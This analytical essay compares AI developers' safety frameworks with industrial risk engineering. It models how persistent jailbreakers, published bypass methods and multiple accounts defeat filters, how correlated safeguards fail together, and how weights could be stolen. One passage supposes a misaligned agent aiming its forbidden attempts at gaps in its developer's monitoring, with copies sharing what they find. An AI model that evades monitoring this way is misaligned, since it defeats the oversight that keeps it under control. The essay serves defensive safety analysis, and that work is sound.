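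Three of the six authors had also helped write the proposal that supplied the criteria, so a low score may partly reflect a disagreement about what a framework should contain. The authors scored companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise. But a reader can check fairly easily whether a document states a maximum probability of harm.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, reached similar findings in November 2025, when it compared eight companies. It found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paired capability thresholds with required safeguards, but described them mostly in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic's deployment safeguards had to be robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse, without a figure for how many attempts could succeed.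 Meta had capability tiers that determined whether it would release a model or stop developing it, but no matching KCIs.

xAI's framework of August 2025 did contain numbers. The company undertook that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, measured on an internal set of benign and restricted questions. Read as a PFD, this is a limit of 0.05, which is in the range of SIL 1. But xAI did not connect the limit to any threat scenario or say how often it would tolerate the harm, so nobody can tell whether 0.05 is strict enough. With the hypothetical figures above, the first model would cause 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 attacks a year, ten times the tolerance. The more capable model would cause 0.05 a year, or one attack every 20 years, while meeting exactly the same limit.

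Measuring by question is also doubtful. A weapons project might require answers to many questions, so the share of questions a model answers is not the share of projects it helps. Someone who asked 100 restricted questions could expect up to five answers, which might be useless on their own or might be the ones the project most needed.

xAI's other numerical limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie. This measures a tendency of the model and not the performance of a safeguard against it. Even if a developer treated it as a PFD, a safeguard that failed half the time would fall well short of SIL 1.

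### Company frameworks in 2026

Anthropic has since moved further from a fixed tolerance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". A rewrite that took effect in February 2026 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is on balance better than commitments that a company won't keep.

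The current policy still pairs capabilities with controls. A model reaches one threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. At that point, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the company's products or stolen weights. This covers both routes in the worked example but gives no figure for "significantly". Anthropic plans to keep its own filters at least as robust as its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained to block requests for help with such weapons. That standard compares new safeguards with earlier ones and does not depend on what the model can do.

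Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes another goal, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. The company completed this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. In a fuel depot, this would be a better proof test. It helps to show how often the safeguard fails, but the depot's operator would still need to know what failure rate is acceptable.

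Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades many of its conclusions in words. Its headings describe one form of misalignment as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from another as "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company also raised its assessment of one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents. As in a risk matrix, nobody can compare a step from "very low" to "low" with a tolerable frequency until these words are given figures.

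OpenAI goes further towards defining the harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people or more also includes a frequency, one in 5,000 a year. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm for several kinds of risk, but its criteria for accepting a risk include no maximum probability. It reviews the model's capability tier, allows a safety margin and uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having done so, a cautious rule that process engineers would recognise. It says it has done this in the past.

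OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face also contributed to the slowdown. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Once a model does, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, even during development. This sequence follows the rule that Campos and colleagues propose, except that the framework doesn't give a number for what counts as sufficient.

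The numerical targets for the new monitoring are time limits. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The interlock on the rotating blade had a similar time limit, but it also had to meet a SIL. OpenAI has specified the action, the time limit and the safe state (a paused run), but not the highest acceptable probability that the monitors miss the activity or that staff fail to pause it.

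Google DeepMind uses security levels as its main control thresholds. The September 2025 version of its framework matched each capability threshold for misuse with a recommended level from a scale published by the research institute RAND. In an announcement that month, which it later updated, Google DeepMind (2025) describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its risk assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, added lower capability levels that prompt an assessment before a model becomes critical. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Level 2+", which includes extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The security levels describe which attackers the defences should withstand, so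 a developer using one in the worked example would still have to estimate the yearly chance of theft.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to set criteria for accepting each systemic risk and to use those criteria when deciding whether to develop, release or continue using a model. Signatories must also allow a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong or a safeguard fails.

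CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria are risk tiers. Companies must define measurable tiers in advance, based on the model's capabilities. In Campos and colleagues' terms, these are KRI thresholds. A company may add an estimate of how often harm would occur, but a capability-based tier does not itself include a tolerable frequency. The company also decides what level of risk is acceptable.

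CSET thinks defining risk tolerance in advance still matters because it prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. That protection lasts only until the company revises its document. Anthropic (2026) publishes its policy's revision history with reasons for each change, and between February and July 2026 it issued five versions, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Some revisions are reasonable, since knowledge of the risks is changing quickly. Stelling and colleagues argue, however, that without published reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from a weaker commitment, and that an explicit tolerance would make any weakening easier to see.

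### Who should fix the tolerance

Campos and colleagues believe regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. They point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The argument for leaving the decision to a regulator is much the same as at Sizewell B. Most of the people who would suffer from an accident don't profit from the plant, and a company that chooses its own limit can choose one that its existing safeguards already meet.

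The aviation figure also depends on a unit of exposure that everyone accepts. If 27,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year, one failure per billion hours would mean about one every 12 years across the fleet. A regulator can judge whether that is low enough. For AI, the regulator would have to decide whether to count conversations, users, models or years. As more people used AI, a fixed limit per conversation would permit more harm each year, whereas a fixed yearly limit for the whole industry would permit less harm per conversation.

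No AI regulator has set such a figure. The European code leaves the choice to companies. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Companies can therefore comply more easily if they promise very little than if they promise a specific tolerance, which gives them a reason to keep their wording vague. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development.

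A regulator choosing a number would also lack a reference point. Most companies base their LOPA targets on well-protected plants, but no comparable group of AI models has a long safe record at dangerous levels of capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats structured safety arguments as a goal, and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

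In the meantime, Campos and colleagues want each developer to state its own tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Their illustrative limit of 10% a year for damage to critical infrastructure would need such a justification. If the damage killed 50 people, that limit would be 500 times the frequency above which HSE considers such an accident intolerable.

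Anthropic proposes that third parties judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, ideally under harmonised national rules. Developers could then no longer approve their own work, and nobody would have to calculate a probability. But reviewers would still have to decide what "significantly more likely" means. If one reviewer would accept at most one attack every 2,000 years and another would accept one every 20, they could agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts.

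## Attackers who choose when and how to test a safeguard

When engineers multiply the demand rate by the PFD, they assume that demands occur independently of whether the safeguard will fail. This is reasonable at a fuel depot, where a broken trip doesn't make a filling error more likely. The hypothetical target for an AI model, a failure in no more than one attempt in 200, depends on the same assumption. But people who want help with a weapon can look for cases in which the model's safeguards will fail.

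The objection to using a PFD against such people runs as follows:

1. A PFD is an average over all the demands on a safeguard.
2. An attacker chooses the demand that seems most likely to succeed.
3. An attacker who fails can try again, and one who succeeds can tell others how.
4. The average therefore does not predict how often attackers will succeed.

### What an average leaves out

An attacker at a depot gains little by choosing when to act. The trip with a yearly test and a PFD of 0.0044 is most likely to be broken just before the test, when the probability is 0.0088, so deliberately overfilling the tank then would only double the chance of an overflow compared with a random moment. Knowing whether the trip is broken would help far more. Among 1,000 such depots, about four have a broken trip at any given time. An attacker who knew which four and targeted only those would face a PFD of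 1, although the average over all the depots would still be 0.0044.

Anyone with an account can send an AI model a request and see how it responds, whereas few outsiders can inspect a depot's level switch.

The average also depends on who has made the demands so far. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with invented records of two kinds of terrorist attack.

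| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups, and A succeeds four times as often overall only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against A. If the attackers then switched to B, the success rate in each group would roughly double. An AI developer could make the same mistake when comparing its filters' failure rates in different subjects, if skilled users had concentrated on one subject and beginners on another.

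### Attackers who respond to the defence

Brown and Cox criticised the use of *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) for terrorism. PRA is a family of methods developed for engineered systems such as nuclear reactors. Analysts use them to estimate the probability of each event leading to an accident. In the version Brown and Cox criticised, the US Department of Homeland Security multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by its consequences. The first two factors correspond to the demand rate and the PFD.

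They object that attackers can change both factors in response to the defence, or even to the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too difficult. The attacks the experts thought most likely would then never happen. A different attacker might wait to act until the chance of success passes some level. The probability that an attack succeeds then depends on the attacker's patience, which is not in the formula.

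Keeping the analysis secret does not remove the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. Since the attacker should prefer B, by a simple calculation the defender should spend all the money on defending against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and turns to A if it won't, defending against B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the money saves 576,000. Brown and Cox accept that if the attacker can learn only a little, defending against B alone is still right.

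Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, replied with Collins in *Letter to the Editor* (2011). They objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The counterexamples do refute the claim that multiplying the three factors is always a sound guide, but they do not show how often it misleads in practice. The doubt about scale also still applies to the alternative methods.

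Other researchers keep the probabilities but model the attacker's decisions. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found it hard to judge the probability of each attacker decision directly, particularly when attackers adapt. Models that represent the attacker's choices break this judgement into smaller parts and show how the risk changes after each new defence. The demand rate, which LOPA treats as an input, depends partly on the safeguards in these models.

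In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) consider probabilistic risk assessment impractical for systems built on language models, especially against adversaries who adapt. They recommend strategies that don't need probabilities, such as several layers of varied filters and designs that hand over to a human when something looks wrong. They object partly because evidence is lacking now, and they expect estimated frequencies to become more useful as data accumulate.

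### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each request has a probability *p* of getting past an AI model's safeguards, and that one try does not affect the next. The chance that a person who makes *n* tries succeeds at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Tries per person | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 4.9% |

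A safeguard that fails on one request in 200 fails against about two in five people who try 100 times. To keep the probability of failure per person at 0.005, the developer needs a PFD per request of about 0.00005, which raises the requirement under IEC 61508 from SIL 2 to SIL 4. For people who try 1,000 times, the required PFD per request would be about 0.000005, which is lower than engineers may claim for any single safety system.

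A developer therefore has to state whether its target applies to each request or each person. In the earlier hypothetical case, 50 people a year would cause 0.1 attacks without safeguards, and the tolerance was one attack in 2,000 years. If the failure rate is 0.005 per request and each person makes 100 tries, there would be about 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years.

An attacker may need more than one successful request, which helps the developer. If a project needs answers to ten separate questions, and the attacker tries each 100 times, the chance of getting all ten is only about one in 11,000. But this protection depends on the attacker giving up, because with 1,000 tries at each question the chance rises to 94%. Both figures assume that success with one question doesn't help with the next.

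The table can be too pessimistic because real tries are not independent. A measured failure rate of 0.005 might mean that everyone has the same small chance on every request, or that one person in 200 knows a method that always works and nobody else succeeds. In the second case, 100 tries are no better than one, and only 0.5% of people get through. As long as nobody learns from one try to the next, an average failure rate of 0.005 means at most a 39% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. If people do learn, or if someone who knows the method publishes it, the average rises and the old measurement no longer applies.

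### Why filters resemble the high-demand case

If fifty people each send 100 requests a year, the filter faces 5,000 demands a year, far above the limit for low-demand mode. A filter that misses an occasional request because of its wording can still catch the next one, whereas a broken trip stays broken. But once a reliable way past the filter is public, the filter is much more like a broken trip, because it fails for everyone who uses that method until the developer fixes the flaw.

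The useful quantities are then how often someone finds such a method and how long it keeps working. Suppose people publish two a year and the developer takes two weeks to block each. The safeguards can be bypassed for 28 days a year, or about 7.7% of the time. For someone who knows the current methods and tries on a random day, the PFD is at least 0.077, which is SIL 1 at best. To cut the bypassable time to 0.5% of the year, the developer would have to block each method within about 22 hours. Even then, Brown and Cox's patient attacker can wait for the next published method and use it at once.

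*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats such repairs as a safeguard in their own right. In its hypothetical system, the developer collects successful jailbreaks from its output filters, the internet and a programme that pays people to report them, then adds them to the training data for the model and the filters. This shortens the time a known method stays useful, but it cannot help with a method that its finder keeps private and the filters do not detect.

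### What detection and bans can do

The developer in the same safety case also bans accounts and reports users to law enforcement. Bans matter because they limit the number of tries. Suppose each blocked request leads to a ban with probability *b*. Every request then ends in success, in a ban, or in another chance to try. For someone who never gives up, the chance of succeeding before the ban is:

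*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

The table uses *p* = 0.005 and allows the person 100 tries.

| Chance of a ban after a blocked request | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| No bans | 39% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

If every blocked request ended the attempt for good, each person's chance of success would equal the chance per request, and the original target of 0.005 would be enough. But a ban applies to an account, and a person may be able to open several. With a 10% chance of a ban after each blocked request, somebody who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about a 39% chance of success overall, the same as with 100 tries and no bans. The protection that bans provide therefore depends heavily on the checks that connect an account to a real person.

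Strict bans also hurt honest users. If the filters wrongly block one harmless request in 1,000, and a user sends 1,000 a year, a ban for every blocked request would shut out 63% of such users within a year. If only one in ten blocked requests led to a ban, about 10% would still be shut out. A developer can reduce wrongful bans by having staff review accounts first, but the attacker can continue during the review.

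The prospect of a police report may stop some people from trying at all, which would lower the demand rate without changing the PFD. A filling error cannot be deterred, and Brown and Cox point out that deterrence has no role in PRA for safety systems.

### Are most misusers persistent?

One objection to the whole argument is that most people who try to misuse a model are neither skilled nor patient. If they give up after two or three requests, the safeguard's failure rate per request is close to its failure rate per person.

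This may well be true of most people, but most of the risk can come from the rest. Suppose that 45 of 50 people make three tries each, the other five make 100 each, and the safeguard fails with probability 0.005 on each try. On average, 0.7 of the 45 and 2.0 of the five succeed at least once. A tenth of the people thus account for about three-quarters of those who succeed. The average chance of success per person is about 0.053, more than ten times the chance per request. The five are probably also better at choosing their requests, which would increase their share further.

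Skilled people may need the model less, however. A trained chemist who gets past the filters may learn little that is new, so the *added* risk could still come mainly from novices. The example safety case concentrates on novices for this reason. It recommends a *red team*, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards in a test, with at least the resources a novice would have. Members may take the harmful requests in any order and send any input they like. The developer then plots the number of requests each member fulfils against the time spent. This curve is more informative about persistence than a PFD is, because it shows how much effort it takes to get a given amount of help.

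The test still has to represent real novices, including their ability to copy methods from others. An unskilled person who copies a published method is as capable, for that one purpose, as the person who found it. The US National Academies also caution, in the context of bioterrorism, that red teaming reveals weaknesses but does not directly show which defence is the better investment.

A developer can define a failure probability against attackers, but must specify the kind of attacker and the effort allowed. For example, it might claim that no more than one novice in 200 gets usable help within 40 hours, given the methods public at the time. That claim would lapse when a new method appeared.

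### Malevolent action in the functional safety standards

IEC 61508 leaves most of this problem to other standards. Its third edition requires engineers to consider in the hazard analysis whether someone might deliberately overfill the tank or disable the trip. For guidance on how to respond, the scope text in Genorma's catalogue refers them to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, and to the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. The BSI draft also calls protective measures "essential" in all relevant phases if an assessment identifies a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk.

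The scope text gives no reason for the exclusion, which could be due to a division of labour between committees as easily as to doubt about the mathematics. That doubt does appear in the guidance for process plants. *Cyber Security in Industry*, a presentation from InstMC, a British professional body for measurement and control engineers, says the second edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of each safety system, covering threats, consequences and likelihood. Yet it describes the usual formula, threat times vulnerability times severity, as conceptual and without a mathematical basis. Geddes and Hatch (2019), in *CHASE*, report that HSE's guidance recognises how hard it is to predict the likelihood of an attack and warns that past attacks are no indication of future ones. For random hardware failures, by contrast, past records are the main evidence.

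Geddes and Hatch use a simplified diagram of Buncefield's Tank 912, not the depot's real network, to illustrate how an attacker might reach a tank. In the diagram, the attacker could get in through the ordinary control system or the safety system. Someone who controlled both could overfill the tank and disable the trip at the same time. Accidents would then be as frequent as successful intrusions, and multiplying by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) would no longer be justified.

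In 2017, attackers placed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack in an indictment made public in 2022. According to the indictment, the attackers meant to stop the safety system from working, but their malware caused a fault, and the system's fail-safe design shut the plant down twice. The plant could not have anticipated the attack from the controllers' calculated PFD, which covered random faults and not the chance that someone would tamper with the controllers.

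HSE's *Cyber security* now treats protection against deliberate attack as part of the safety of a major-hazard plant. A depot therefore has to meet both safety and security requirements, and a low PFD does not make up for poor security.

### Levels defined by the attacker

IEC 62443 does not need an attack frequency because it defines its security levels by the type of attacker a system should withstand. The levels start at 0, where no protection is necessary, according to InstMC's definitions.

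| Security level | Violation to withstand | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional, by simple means | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

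Geddes and Hatch call security levels "similar to but very distinct from" SILs. As with a SIL, a company sets a target level from a risk assessment before choosing the equipment. It then distinguishes that target from the level the components are capable of and the level the finished system achieves. But security level 3 corresponds to a kind of opponent, not to a range of failure probabilities as SIL 3 does.

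In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND used the same approach for the theft of AI model weights. They defined five security levels, along with categories of attacker that range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-resourced state operations. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each was for each category of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company one of them heads. An attacker needs only one of these to work, so if each had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who could try all 38 would have about a 32% chance of stealing the weights, while a developer that averaged over the attacks would put the chance at only 1%.

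*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines the highest level, level 5, as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise may be years ahead of what is public. RAND has also extended the scheme from weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, which are harder to contain because they are spread across documents, code and people's memories.

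These levels give security staff a definite target to design for and test against, even when nobody knows how often attacks will come. They also focus attention on the strongest plausible attacker, whereas an average would mix that attacker with thousands of amateurs. But a level doesn't specify how many attackers are stronger than the one it describes, and the yearly chance of theft depends on them. If attackers beyond the chosen level tried once every 50 years and succeeded half the time, and weaker attackers never succeeded, the yearly chance of theft would be 1%. A level also becomes less useful if attackers improve, for example because AI models give a group with moderate resources the skills that once required a state.

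### Demands from the model itself

A demand can also come from the AI model, for example when a model working as an agent attempts something its developer has forbidden. Campos and colleagues therefore include restricting such a model under containment, and Gutfraind and Bier argue that designers must increasingly consider language models as potential adversaries. If the forbidden action is a simple mistake, its timing is unrelated to whether the developer's monitoring will fail, as with a stuck gauge. If the model is pursuing a goal its developer does not share, and can work out what the monitoring tends to miss, its attempts will concentrate on those gaps, as a human attacker's would. Many copies of one model might each find the same gap, so none would have to publish it for the others. The developer has more control over the model than over outsiders, because it can record every action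 and stop all the copies at once. If it stopped them all after the first blocked attempt and did not restart them unchanged, a safeguard that failed one time in 200 would have a 0.5% chance of letting a forbidden action through. If it let them continue through 100 independent attempts, the chance would again be 39%.

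## Independence between safeguards

If an AI model fails to refuse a request for help with a weapon, a filter may still block the response. Suppose each safeguard misses one such request in ten. An analyst using LOPA would multiply 0.1 by 0.1 and conclude that one request in 100 gets past both. The product is correct only if the filter catches nine in ten of the requests that the model failed to refuse.

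### What independence means

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, use the standard statistical definition. Two events are independent if each has the same probability whether or not the other has occurred. For two safeguards, A and B, the probability that both fail on the same demand is always:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

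An analyst who multiplies the PFDs of safeguards A and B uses B's average PFD over all demands in place of B's probability of failing on the demands that A misses. The two figures are the same if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the analyst can conclude very little from the PFDs alone about how often both safeguards fail. Two safeguards that each fail on one demand in ten could fail together on one demand in ten, or never, depending on how much the demands they miss overlap.

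Independent safeguards still sometimes fail at the same time. At Buncefield the gauge and the level switch failed on the same night, but that alone doesn't show that the failures were connected. The switch was already inoperable, so it would have failed even if the gauge had worked.

Engineers have several ways to make shared failures less likely, and people sometimes mistake these for independence. *Redundancy* means having more than one safeguard for the same job, such as two level switches on a tank. *Diversity* means the safeguards differ in design, such as a float switch and a radar gauge. *Physical separation* means keeping them apart so one fire can't destroy both. A depot could have all three and still lose both safeguards if a technician used the same faulty procedure to calibrate them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three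 parts of a triply redundant system.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards together because of one shared cause, such as a power cut or that faulty calibration procedure. Engineers usually estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*. They assume that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable the whole group, and that the rest occur independently. For *n* safeguards, each with a PFD of *p*:

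PFD of the group ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

The table gives the results for safeguards with a PFD of 0.1.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards | Ten safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why correlation matters for AI by comparing ten fully independent safeguards with ten fully correlated ones. Even a small fraction of shared failures can remove most of the benefit of having several safeguards. With β at 0.1, all ten safeguards fail together 100 million times as often as they would if they were independent.

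The effect is also large in ordinary engineering. The 61508 Association analysed a pressure trip with two valves, either of which is enough on its own. Based on the Association's data, one valve alone would have a PFD of about 0.0095. Adding a second, fully independent valve would reduce that to about 0.00012. With β at 10%, the Association calculates a PFD of 0.00105 for the pair, about 90% of it from shared causes. Halving β would lower the pair's PFD by more than 40%.

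IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β and adjusts the estimate for larger groups. For example, the Association raises β from 10% to 15% for three sensors of which two must work. But the Association finds that engineers typically use the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. This is cautious, but it means a company gets no credit for measures that lower β, such as separate power supplies or different maintenance staff.

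### Demands that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can also fail together even when no single cause disables both. Suppose two valves have nothing in common except the date of their yearly test. Each is most likely to be broken just before the test, so their probabilities of failure peak at the same time. With a failure rate λ and a test interval T, each valve's average PFD is λT ÷ 2, and multiplying the two averages gives (λT)² ÷ 4. The correct average for the pair is (λT)² ÷ 3, a third higher. Technicians could remove this excess by testing the valves six months apart.

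For software, the main source of variation is the difficulty of the demand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that when one version of a program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult. A second version is therefore more likely than usual to fail on it, even if separate teams wrote the two versions without contact.

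Suppose 90% of demands are easy, and a safeguard misses each of these with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and it misses each of these with probability 0.91. A second and third safeguard have the same miss probabilities on the same demands, and the three fail independently on any particular demand.

| Probability of a miss | Easy demands (90%) | Hard demands (10%) | All demands | If independent overall |
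|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two safeguards | 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.01 |
| Three safeguards | 0.000001 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.001 |

The second safeguard prevents only about 17% of the failures that remain after the first, because 91% of the demands that get past the first are hard ones, and the second misses most of those too. Fitting the beta-factor model to the result for two safeguards would give a β of about 0.83, even though the safeguards share no parts, staff or mistakes.

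In general, for two safeguards of this kind:

probability that both miss = (average PFD)² + variance of the difficulty

Here a demand's difficulty is the probability that one safeguard misses it. In the example, the variance in difficulty is 0.073, over seven times the 0.01 an analyst would get by multiplying the PFDs. The product is correct only if every demand is equally difficult. Attackers, who deliberately send hard requests, would get past both safeguards 83% of the time.

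### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Much of the evidence on independence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, three fairly reliable versions make a very reliable system.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

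Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Some programmers had made the same error in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

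Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous development method would have removed most of the faults. They also criticised the testing and the small size of the task, and said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) points out that the critics had not tested for independence. They had counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The critics' long specification had also prescribed much of the design, which left less room for diversity. A separate NASA study with 20 programs and 921,000 simulated uses, whose team included one of the critics, confirmed that failures were not independent.

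The reply answers the claim that careless programming caused the result, since the students' programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were published. It does not show how professionals working on large systems would compare. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they studied and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

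Les Hatton argued in 1997 that voting among several versions of a program works well enough to be worth using. According to Daniels and Tudor, he estimated from a single experiment that a voted system of three versions would be five to nine times as reliable as a typical single version. He thought this was a good reason to use several versions when failures are serious, because nobody knew how to write one really good version. Daniels and Tudor want wider evidence, since the estimate depends on that one experiment and on the programming practices of its time.

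Averages in Knight and Leveson's reply suggest an even larger gain. A single version failed on 0.0007 of the cases and a group of three on 0.00004, an improvement of roughly 17 times. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied an improvement of more than 600 times. Using three versions would have helped a company considerably, but calculating the benefit by multiplication would have led it to underestimate its failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

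European and American aviation regulators still disagree about how to use diverse software. Daniels and Tudor report that the European regulator promotes separately developed software because it will not accept careful development alone as protection against a common fault that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. But separate programming teams can't protect against an error in the requirements if they all work from the same document.

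### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five AI coding agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Where the specification asked about the smallest circle containing three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This error appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

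Groups of three programs using a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Adding another program with the circle error to those that already shared it made no difference.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming problems and twelve models. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that would have resulted if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

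### Which AI safeguards fail together

The safeguards on an AI model often have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. A developer may use the same examples of harmful requests to train the model's refusals and its filters. It may also use smaller models from the same family as the protected model to build the filters and a monitor that reviews suspicious conversations. If the examples omit one way of asking for dangerous information, the refusals, filters and monitor are all likely to have trouble with such requests. Theft of the weights is a common cause in the ordinary engineering sense, because it defeats all the safeguards around the model at once.

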